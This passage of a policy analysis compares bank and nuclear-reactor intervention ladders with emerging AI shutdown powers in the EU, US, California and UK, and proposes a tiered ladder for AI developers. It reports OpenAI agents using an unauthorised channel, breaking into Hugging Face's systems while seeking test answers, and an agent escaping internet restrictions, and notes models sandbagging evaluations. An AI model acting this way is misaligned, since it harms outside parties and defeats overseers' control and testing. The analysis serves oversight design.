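The bank regimes have powers in almost every column, while the AI powers are mostly information requests and emergency stops. A bank supervisor who is worried but not yet alarmed can freeze one line of business or send in an administrator, whereas a regulator of AI developers could mostly ask for more documents. The EU's mitigation measures come closest to a power between those two extremes, but the Commission has to evaluate the model first. OpenAI's row has entries under management and shareholders,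 but a private foundation holds those powers.

The difference in triggers also makes an AI ladder harder to build. A law can attach different measures to capital ratios of 9%, 7% and 3%, but a test of whether a risk is "imminent" has only two outcomes, so it gives legislators a single threshold.

### What could replace the capital ratio

A replacement should come in degrees, be hard to dispute and give early warning. The developer also shouldn't be able to avoid it by choosing not to look. There are at least four candidates, and each fails at least one of these tests.

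Reported incidents are the easiest to prove. They also vary in severity, since an agent that opens the wrong folder is less worrying than one that enters another company's computers. But the evidence from an incident often comes late, and the supervisor usually depends on the developer to report it.

Overdue safety findings come earlier, and could have triggered an order at Silicon Valley Bank before the run. But the supervisor controls how many findings there are, and can avoid writing them out of timidity or pedantically write so many that the serious ones get lost.

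Capability thresholds could give the earliest warning, because evaluators can test a model before it harms anyone. However, a capable model isn't necessarily a badly controlled one, and models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests. Capability is probably more useful for deciding how seriously to take another trigger, since a gap in monitoring matters more if the model is an expert hacker.

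The last candidate is security failures, including theft of weights. A supervisor could test for weaknesses before any theft occurs by hiring a team to try to reach the weights and seeing how far it gets. The result is a matter of degree and hard to fake, although a developer that is well defended against outsiders may still be poorly defended against its own models.

A sensible ladder would put overdue findings at the bottom, incidents and security failures in the middle, and evidence of dangerous capabilities near the top.

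### How the US nuclear regulator grades reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a ladder that does not rely on a financial ratio since 2000. Its inspectors grade each problem they find by its importance to safety, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (high). Operators also report performance indicators every quarter, and these get the same colours. NRC then uses a table called the action matrix to determine its response from the colours. This is a simplified version of the matrix in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

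| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | White results | Extra inspection of the operator's diagnosis and fix |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Broader inspection; a regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Deep inspection, improvement plan, written commitments; orders are possible |
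| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

The matrix also determines who gets involved. In Column 2, a branch chief can discuss the problem by phone, but once a reactor enters Column 4, its managers are normally expected to appear before the commissioners within six months. The operator is also expected to pay for an outside review of its safety culture, which roughly means whether staff take safety seriously and feel free to raise concerns.

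A finding counts toward a reactor's rating until the operator passes an extra inspection, so the operator can't improve the rating by waiting. For a reactor to leave Column 4, its operator must also meet specific commitments in a letter from the NRC. The NRC can continue some of the additional oversight for another two years.

The matrix leaves room for judgment. Most of the orders available in Column 4 are optional, though staff should consider each one. The NRC can also respond more strongly or more weakly than the matrix prescribes, as NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* explains. Its top staff official must approve each exception and tell the commissioners. This is a good model for limiting forbearance because it makes an identifiable official responsible for each decision to be lenient.

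### How well the matrix has worked

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona is a good example of the NRC's public rating system working. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), whose review is otherwise often critical of the NRC, recounts that the owner dismissed the first bad results as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The extra inspections then found several more problems. As the reactors fell through the next columns, the owner replaced the plant's senior managers. The NRC did not have to order the change, which suggests that a public rating with escalating consequences can achieve some of what a power to dismiss managers would.

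The strongest evidence against the NRC's oversight comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. Until then, inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance Green, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) notes that the NRC named the plant among the country's top performers on the same day in April that it reported the most serious loss of safety margin since the Three Mile Island accident. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have spotted or prevented the corrosion. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown needed to inspect for cracks.

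The matrix therefore has the same basic flaw as bank capital, because it sorts problems that someone has already found. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) examines 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% became apparent on their own or came from inspections after an event, follow-up of operators' reports, or samples by inspectors stationed at the plant. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. The NRC's other planned team inspections, which take much of its time, apparently produced few of the serious findings.

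Reactors now spend most of their time in the mildest columns. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) reports an average column of 1.22 across 106 reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had the worst average, 2.28. Only two plants have entered Column 3 since 2016. The NRC attributes this to better performance, which is plausible after 25 years of practice, but lenient inspections would produce the same numbers.

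GAO reported in 2013 that the NRC's regional offices also differed in how they identified and resolved findings. The NRC (2013) replied that the differences were in minor findings, and that the numbers of serious ones were more similar. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI regulator, because serious findings would trigger the harsh measures.

The NRC was also slow to examine how operators manage safety. A 2006 GAO review found that the NRC had been reluctant to assess safety culture because it regarded this as the managers' responsibility. AI supervisors would also be tempted to leave safety culture to managers, even though management was the problem at Credit Suisse.

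In January 2026 the NRC loosened the matrix. Three White results in one area of performance used to put a reactor in Column 3, but now any number of them leaves it in Column 2. Staff argued that no plant had reached Column 3 in that way since 2015. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the approval, and NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners voted against part of the package. Two months later the NRC voted for further changes, which together with other recent and proposed ones cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

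An AI regulator shouldn't copy the first change. The NRC has decades of experience with similar reactors and can estimate how much a fault raises the risk of an accident. Nobody can make that estimate for a frontier model, so several small warnings may be the only sign of a large problem.

### Why a developer might hide an incident

Any trigger based on incidents gives developers a reason to record fewer of them. A developer could monitor its agents less closely, describe an escape as part of a test, or investigate slowly to avoid establishing what happened. Slow investigation could delay reporting under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, because the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days from when the company becomes aware of the incident,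 Anadolu reports.

Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a halt that costs the developer $50 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator would discover a concealed one. On average, hiding the incident is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $250 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for not reporting is up to $1 million a day. If the concealment lasts 200 days, the expected fine is at most 20% of $200 million, or $40 million, which is $10 million less than the cost of the halt.

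A legislator could raise the fine, but other remedies are cheaper. Protected whistleblowers and embedded evaluators might raise the chance of discovery to 50% and the expected fine to $100 million. The regulator could also treat honest developers more gently. If the halt after a prompt report cost only $20 million, reporting would be the better choice even at the original odds of discovery.

The NRC has just adopted the gentler approach. It no longer counts White findings that operators identify themselves, though it still inspects the fix. Staff estimated that about a fifth of White findings in the previous decade would have qualified for this exemption. An AI regulator could do the same for small problems inside a developer's own systems, but it shouldn't ignore a problem that reaches anyone else's systems.

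### The break-in and what followed

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the July break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

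| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin communicating through a channel that OpenAI hasn't authorised |
| 11–13 July | During an internal cybersecurity test, agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
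| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |

About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, by METR's count. They were looking for a way to pass the test and don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, running with reduced safeguards. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways it didn't want.

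OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Their 91 pages therefore couldn't show who had known what in May or June, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents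 that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both months, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what evidence it needed to restart.

### Which powers would have applied

The next table applies the bills and Anthropic's draft as if they had been law in July 2026, but uses the EU's actual dates.

| Regime or draft | Would it have applied? | Earliest day | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
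| EU AI Act | Yes for any model on the EU market; disputed for the internal model | 2 August, when enforcement powers began | Information request, then an evaluation |
| US export-control letter | Only by stretching the law | 20 July | Licence for foreign access, with American staff free to continue testing |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes, if somebody told it | May | Mitigation; its power over internal testing is unclear |
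| State attorneys general | Yes | 21 July | Subpoena or lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes for reporting; uncertain for an emergency order | 20 July, with a report due by 23 July | Special assessment, and perhaps a halt to internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | 20 July, with a report due by 4 August | Anything from reduced computing power to shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | Uncertain | 20 July, plus the time a judge needs | Suspension |

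The most useful power in the table may be the special assessment in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could require one of a very large developer at any time, including after a critical safety incident, which the bill defines to include loss of control of a model. A licensed verifier could then have examined the events of May and June without OpenAI's permission. An emergency order is less certain, because the commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could have cited the agents' hacking ability, but OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only looking for test answers.

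The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, because the Act's emergency powers generally exclude behaviour during controlled testing. Anadolu therefore treats the break-in as a warning, not necessarily as an event that would have activated the law. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that the exclusion ends when a model affects anyone outside the test.

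How useful bank powers would have been depends on what triggers them. Prompt corrective action would not have applied, since OpenAI wasn't short of capital. A supervisor with British powers could have banned the tests as soon as it learned of the unauthorised channel, because it doesn't need to wait for a breach. One with EU bank powers might have called the missed warnings serious irregularities and replaced managers.

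A bigger problem with all three American drafts is that a stop order could only have prevented a later attack. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. To prevent it, somebody would have had to act between May and early July, when there were warnings but no emergency.

### An illustrative ladder

This five-tier ladder shows how a law could cover those two months. All thresholds, deadlines and sums in the ladder and in the examples that follow are the author's illustrations, not taken from any law or bill.

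| Tier | Trigger | Measures | Deadline | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain | One serious safety finding or internal incident | Report, then a plan; supervisor reads the logs | Report in 3 days, plan in 14 | Supervisor's team leader | Reconsideration by the supervisor |
| 2. Fix | A finding open for 30 days, or three open at once | Binding order to fix; no more tests of that kind until an outsider has checked the safeguards | 30 days to fix | Supervisor's head of division | Later court review |
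| 3. Restrict | A model affects an outside system without permission, an outsider gains access to weights, or the developer misses a Tier 2 deadline | Halt to the affected tests and internal uses | Immediate; lapses after 14 days unless renewed with reasons | Head of the supervisor | Court hearing on suspension within 7 days |
| 4. Oversee | Two Tier 3 cases in a year, or deliberate concealment | Administrator approves restarts; regulator vets the safety chief; no payouts to owners until the fix has funding | Takes effect after 5 days; lasts up to 6 months | Supervisor's independent board | Hearing before it takes effect, then fast court review |
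| 5. Stop | Strong evidence that a model could cause mass harm, or that the developer can't stop it or secure its weights | Halt to training, release and internal use | Immediate; lapses after 7 days | Head of the supervisor | Only a judge can extend it |

The supervisor could start at any tier whose trigger a developer has met. If it did nothing, it would have to record its reasons and send them to an outside auditor. Findings that a developer reported and fixed within 30 days wouldn't count towards the three in Tier 2. This exemption is borrowed from the NRC, which rewards honesty in the same way.

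If OpenAI's staff had recognised the unauthorised channel as a serious problem on 15 May, the company would have had to file a report by 18 May and a plan by 29 May. If the problem had still been open on 14 June, 27 days before the attack began, Tier 2 would have stopped similar tests until an outsider had checked the safeguards.

Tier 3 would have applied from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI could have had a court hearing by 27 July, and the halt would have lapsed on 3 August unless the supervisor gave reasons to renew it. The incident of 20 September would have been a second Tier 3 case, because the agent again reached an outside system. An administrator could have been in place by 25 September, about when OpenAI announced its own broader pause. Unlike with that pause, OpenAI would have needed somebody else's consent to restart.

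Tier 5 probably wouldn't have applied. The agents were good at hacking, but their search for test answers is weak evidence of mass harm, and OpenAI contained them.

This test favours the ladder unfairly, because its triggers were written after the incident. The comparison also assumes that staff in May would have understood what they saw and reported it. If they had dismissed it, the ladder would have started in July like the other powers, unless a supervisor had been reading the logs. An outside check in June could also have missed the weakness that the agents later used.

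### Reversing a false alarm

Suppose instead that the first evidence on 20 July was wrong and another company's agents had entered Hugging Face. The supervisor orders a Tier 3 halt that day. OpenAI produces its logs, and the court suspends the order at the hearing on 27 July. Testing resumes, the supervisor publishes a correction, and the case no longer counts towards Tier 4.

If the halt costs $2 million a day in idle staff and computers, the mistake costs $14 million. Without the early hearing it would have cost $28 million. Now suppose that four out of five Tier 3 halts are mistakes that end after a week, and the fifth is justified and lasts the full 14 days. The five halts together cost $84 million, so the ladder is worthwhile if the justified halt prevents more than $84 million in harm. A serious cyberattack can easily cost more than that, so a supervisor could tolerate many false alarms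 at this tier.

Under Tier 5, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could lose about $385 million in a week. Customers who depend on the model would suffer too, and some may not come back. Tier 5 therefore requires stronger evidence, and a judge has to decide whether it continues into a second week. Tier 4 costs less but is harder to undo, because researchers who leave in protest won't necessarily return when the administrator leaves. For this reason, the administrator works alongside the existing managers.

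The government could compensate developers for halts that turn out to be mistaken. This would be fair and would make developers less inclined to fight every order. But if the money came out of the supervisor's own budget, it would have a new reason to delay ordering a halt. A levy on all frontier developers would be a better source.

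## Where national powers leave gaps

A regulator can use an intervention ladder only on companies within its jurisdiction, and frontier developers, like banks, operate in many countries at once. In 2008, bank supervisors faced situations where the authority with the power to act was in one country and many of the people at risk lived in another.

### Landsbanki's British branch

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, began offering online savings accounts in Britain in 2006 under the name Icesave. Two years later, some 300,000 British savers had more than £4 billion in these accounts. Icesave was a branch, legally part of Landsbanki. Under European rules, Iceland's supervisor was responsible for the soundness of the whole bank. The British supervisor had a much smaller role, mainly checking that the branch had enough cash.

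During 2008 British supervisors grew worried and pressed Landsbanki to turn its London branch into a British subsidiary, a separate company with its own capital. The bank had not done so by 7 October, when it was failing and Iceland's supervisor took it over. Iceland had promised to protect deposits in Iceland, and British officials feared that money in London would be moved out of Britain.

The next day the Treasury froze Landsbanki's British assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Act allows this if the Treasury reasonably believes that someone abroad is acting, or is likely to act, to the detriment of the British economy. No link to terrorism is necessary, but the Treasury's website listed the bank alongside al-Qaeda for a time, and Icelanders were furious. Like the US commerce secretary in June 2026, the Treasury was using a law that people associated with a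 very different threat. The British law at least limited the order to 28 days unless Parliament approved it.

Landsbanki also owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, which the British authorities supervised themselves. They moved Heritable's retail savings to the Dutch bank ING that same week. Icesave's savers also got their money back, but only because Britain compensated them. Britain then spent years recovering the cost from what was left of Landsbanki.

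### Home and host authorities

In banking terms, Iceland's supervisor was the home authority, from the country where a bank is based, and Britain's was a host authority, from another country where the bank operates. After the crisis, governments made more use of supervisory colleges, in which a large bank's home and host authorities meet regularly, share information and plan for emergencies. EU law has required them for cross-border banking groups since the end of 2010.

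A supervisory college helps a host authority learn about trouble earlier. But it doesn't change whom each supervisor answers to, so in a crisis the home authority still has strong reasons to put its own depositors and taxpayers first.

Britain also now generally expects a foreign bank that takes a lot of retail deposits to do so through a subsidiary, which gives British regulators a local company they can control. Silicon Valley Bank turned its British branch into a subsidiary in August 2022. When the American parent failed seven months later, the Bank of England sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. Subsidiaries are expensive, though, because each needs capital that the rest of the group can't use.

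A country could also make a foreign AI developer set up a local company. The EU and South Korea already require some foreign developers to appoint a local representative, which gives officials someone to send an order to, but the engineers and the model can stay abroad. The country could also require a local copy of the weights, controlled by local staff, but that would give thieves another copy to steal.

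### What each government can reach

A government can try to control an AI developer through five things:

- The company itself. A government that can seriously punish the company can influence what it does anywhere.
- Its staff, if they live in the country or want to work there.
- The data centre, which officials can physically enter and switch off.
- The weights, as long as the developer has the only copies.
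- The local market, by banning sales or blocking access.

The table shows what seven governments could do in December 2026 under the laws most likely to apply. It leaves out ordinary criminal law and wartime powers.

| Government | Company | Staff | Data centre | Weights | Local market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Information requests, fines | No specific power | No specific power | Access for testing | Restriction, withdrawal, recall |
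| US federal | Export licences, review of foreign owners | Limits on foreign employees' access | Indirect, through exports of chips | Export licences, unless published | No AI-specific power |
| California | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules | Whistleblower protection only | Must ask a court | Must ask a court | Must ask a court |
| UK | Review of acquisitions | No specific power | Emergency regulations, untried on AI | No specific power | No AI-specific power |
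| China | Orders to correct a breach | Exit bans on security grounds | Operating licences | Export licences for listed technologies | Suspension, blocking of foreign services |
| South Korea | Orders to stop or correct a breach, small fines | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power | The same orders, including for foreign developers |
| Japan | Guidance and advice | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power | Guidance and advice |

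China has the widest reach. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Officials can order a provider to correct a breach and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. But the rules exclude models that haven't been offered to the public, so they don't cover a Chinese developer's internal use, much as the EU's AI Act may not cover an American developer's. Chinese officials also have other ways to press domestic companies, but these are hard to check from outside the country.

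South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and its safety duties cover systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act's. The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every half minute. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

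Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. The government can look into harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, and companies are supposed to cooperate. Many will, because Japanese companies often follow official advice, but a foreign developer that trains its models elsewhere has less reason to cooperate.

The power listed for Britain over data centres comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including ones that prohibit an activity. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. A minister could plausibly use them to close a data centre during a catastrophe, but they would not help with early intervention because the emergency must already have begun or be about to begin.

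### California's proposal for shutdown orders

California has the best claim to be the home regulator of frontier AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Its main law on the subject, SB 53, is about disclosure. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that it intended "to create more transparency". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the law's main features as published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a planned public computing cluster. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025), but nobody can order a developer to stop a model.

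The law also leaves out many incidents that should worry a supervisor. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the legislature's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it on that ground.

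In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. They also want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

California Governor Gavin Newsom moved towards stronger powers in September 2026. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents and a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an outside body would keep checking. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier.

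The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect before any court review, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order.

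This power is better balanced than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could act on a "preliminary determination", while California would need compelling evidence. California would also let a developer go to court immediately, whereas most claims under the federal bill would have to wait for a final order. But the power still comes at the very end. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes it as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

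Other recommendations would fill some of the gaps in the earlier tiers. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and prove that they can shut their models down. Licensed auditors would test models throughout training and deployment, and the state might assign auditors to companies. Companies now choose their own auditors, and a METR employee told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

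None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work for "real shutdown authority".

A California order would bind a company based there, and the company would risk penalties at home if it ignored the order in its Texas data centres. California's position would be weaker if the developer moved its headquarters to Texas. The US Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere, though in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions in other states. A state can write such limits into the law itself. For example, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General would cover only activity with a real connection to California's users, facilities or staff. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the initiative's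 commission could delay some increases in a model's capabilities and issue emergency orders.

### Could California's plan survive the FRONTIER Act?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan. The section would preserve laws that apply to everyone, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting children, and states' own purchasing rules.

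The bill's list of forbidden subjects doesn't include shutdown orders. Section 8, which would create the federal emergency power, is written as the only route for federal officials and doesn't mention states. Read literally, the bill would therefore, surprisingly, leave room for California's plan.

| California's recommendation | Would section 9 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown orders | Probably |
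| A working ability to shut models down | Probably |
| Limits on using AI to design AI | Probably, though a developer would contest it |
| Baseline safety standards | Disputed, since the bill has its own rules for safety frameworks |
| Mandatory testing by licensed auditors | No |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | No |
| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development | No, if its purpose is to reveal catastrophic risk |

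California could keep the power to halt a model but lose most of the information it would need to decide when to use that power. The bill would still let state attorneys general sign up for federal incident reports and verifiers' referrals, but these would come through a federal scheme and on federal deadlines.

Even the shutdown power might not survive in court. American courts sometimes strike down a state rule that obstructs the purpose of a federal law, even if the federal law doesn't expressly override state rules. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags in a 1987 car, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. If the commerce secretary examined a model and decided to leave it running, and California then halted it, the developer would argue that the state had obstructed a deliberate federal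 decision. That argument would be weaker if the secretary had never examined the model.

The two powers can coexist if Congress says which prevails. It could, for instance, let a state order stand for a week while the commerce secretary decides whether to replace it, and have a single court hear both cases. For incident reports, SB 53 already allows the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Trahan's planned rewrite, which would reportedly override only weaker state laws, would remove much of the conflict.

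Commentators disagree about who should regulate frontier AI developers. Arnold and Amdur want Congress to control AI because the technology is so important to national security and foreign relations (*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, 2026). Dean Ball considers frontier model development plainly interstate commerce that deserves a single federal law (quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Rubenstein thinks states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts (*The Myth of Inevitability*, 2026).

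When either of two authorities can halt a model, they are less likely to let a dangerous model through but more likely to halt a safe one by mistake. Suppose each would miss a real danger 30% of the time and wrongly halt a safe model 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both would miss the danger only 9% of the time, but at least one would wrongly halt the safe model almost 10% of the time. A second authority is worth having if dangerous models are common or harmful enough to justify the extra mistaken halts. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both authorities would probably rely on the same evaluators.

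The power seems better placed in federal law in the long run, since much of the evidence may be classified and a halt in San Francisco affects the whole country. No such federal law exists, so a state power that expires once Congress enacts an equivalent one would be a reasonable stopgap.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by issuing an executive order. It directs officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws, challenge them in court and withhold some broadband funding. The order doesn't cancel any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains. By March, the Justice Department had set up a task force to bring the court challenges but hadn't sued anyone.

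California can meanwhile use its general laws, which section 9 would preserve. In its case against OpenAI, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A judge could order changes to OpenAI's work everywhere, but a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with an emergency.

### The British amendment

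In 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers the power to shut down AI systems. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it, as did the campaign group ControlAI, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant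 damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

The minister would have seven days to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and they would take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. These are good ideas, because an untested off switch may not work and a debate within days would discourage abuse.

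But the amendment applies only if the AI system that causes the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so it might not have covered the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, even if that model had been running in Britain. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but as worded it would be unlikely to help until the developer had released the system.

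The other gap is in court oversight. The amendment would let the High Court order compensation and confirm, vary or cancel measures the government takes over a suspected offence, such as closing premises because an operator is breaking the rules. It doesn't clearly give the court the same powers over the original shutdown order. An operator could presumably seek ordinary judicial review of that order, but that remedy is narrower, even though the order is the bigger decision.

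The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. The proposal came up again in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" (reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government then publicly rejected it. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere. The rejection made the power unlikely to pass soon, and no version had become law by December 2026.

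The government is right about the power's limits, but being able to switch something off would still help if a British data centre were the source of the attack or a British hospital were relying on the faulty model. The better criticism is that British users of a foreign model may not be using a British data centre at all. If a minister closed one, the developer could send users' requests to a data centre in Ireland.

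The government's own amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would address this problem through a supplier's customers. A minister could tell certain regulated organisations, including providers of essential services, to stop using the products of a British or foreign supplier if these pose a risk to national security. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and normally consult both the customer and the supplier first.

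These directions suit a host authority well. Britain can tell a British power company not to connect to a model in Texas, even though it can't easily control the model itself. A direction can also be milder than a ban, and might require the company to change how it uses the service or appoint an expert to help it comply. But the minister could keep a direction secret and withhold the reasons, so suppliers might never learn why they had lost a customer.

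Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which Mondaq compares with a proposed American ban. Neither proposal includes much on how to deal with a developer that is becoming careless but whose systems fall short of superintelligence.

### A model stopped in one country out of three

In this invented example, a company based in San Francisco runs its newest model in data centres in Texas (which handles 50% of customers' requests), Ireland (30%) and Japan (20%). Customers in the EU make up 25% of the total, and Ireland handles all their requests. European evaluators find that the model can break into hospital computers, and the Commission orders its withdrawal from the EU market.

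| Activity | What happens after the order |
|---|---|
| Use by EU customers | Stops |
| Use by customers in America and Japan | Continues |
| Requests from outside the EU that Ireland handles, 5% of the total | Disputed, but the company can move them |
| Internal use in San Francisco | Continues |
| Training of the next model in Texas | Continues |

The company loses a quarter of its requests. If it closes the Irish site, Texas and Japan must handle 75% of the original total instead of 70%, an increase of only about 7%. It could also open a new site and copy the model there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second.

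Training is harder to move. A large run needs tens of thousands of connected chips, and few data centres have that many to spare. The company would also need American permission to send the most advanced chips to some countries. An order that stopped training would therefore stay effective for longer than one that stopped customers' use. But in this example only American authorities could order a stop to the training, and they have no law designed for that purpose.

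The order also leaves European hospitals exposed. It stops people in the EU from buying the model, but a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Withdrawing a product from a market protects its customers there, but the likely victims of these attacks never bought the model.

The other governments might not officially learn of the order. The company has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but neither the AI Act nor the Japanese law clearly requires anyone to tell Japan's government about the order. SB 53 requires the company to send California its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a European test result wouldn't normally count as a critical safety incident that it must report. The California Legislature also exempted these assessments and incident reports from public-records requests. The exemption protects security details,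 but it also prevents a Japanese official from obtaining the documents through such a request.

If Washington gave the order instead, the opposite could happen. The June order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners but ended up cutting off everyone. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warns businesses abroad that they could lose American models their operations depend on. Host countries therefore face two risks: the home authority may leave a dangerous model running, or it may switch off a useful one without consulting them.

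### Weights that anyone can copy

No government in the table can recall weights once the developer has published them. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with a home connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about five minutes. After that, the developer doesn't know who has it, and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

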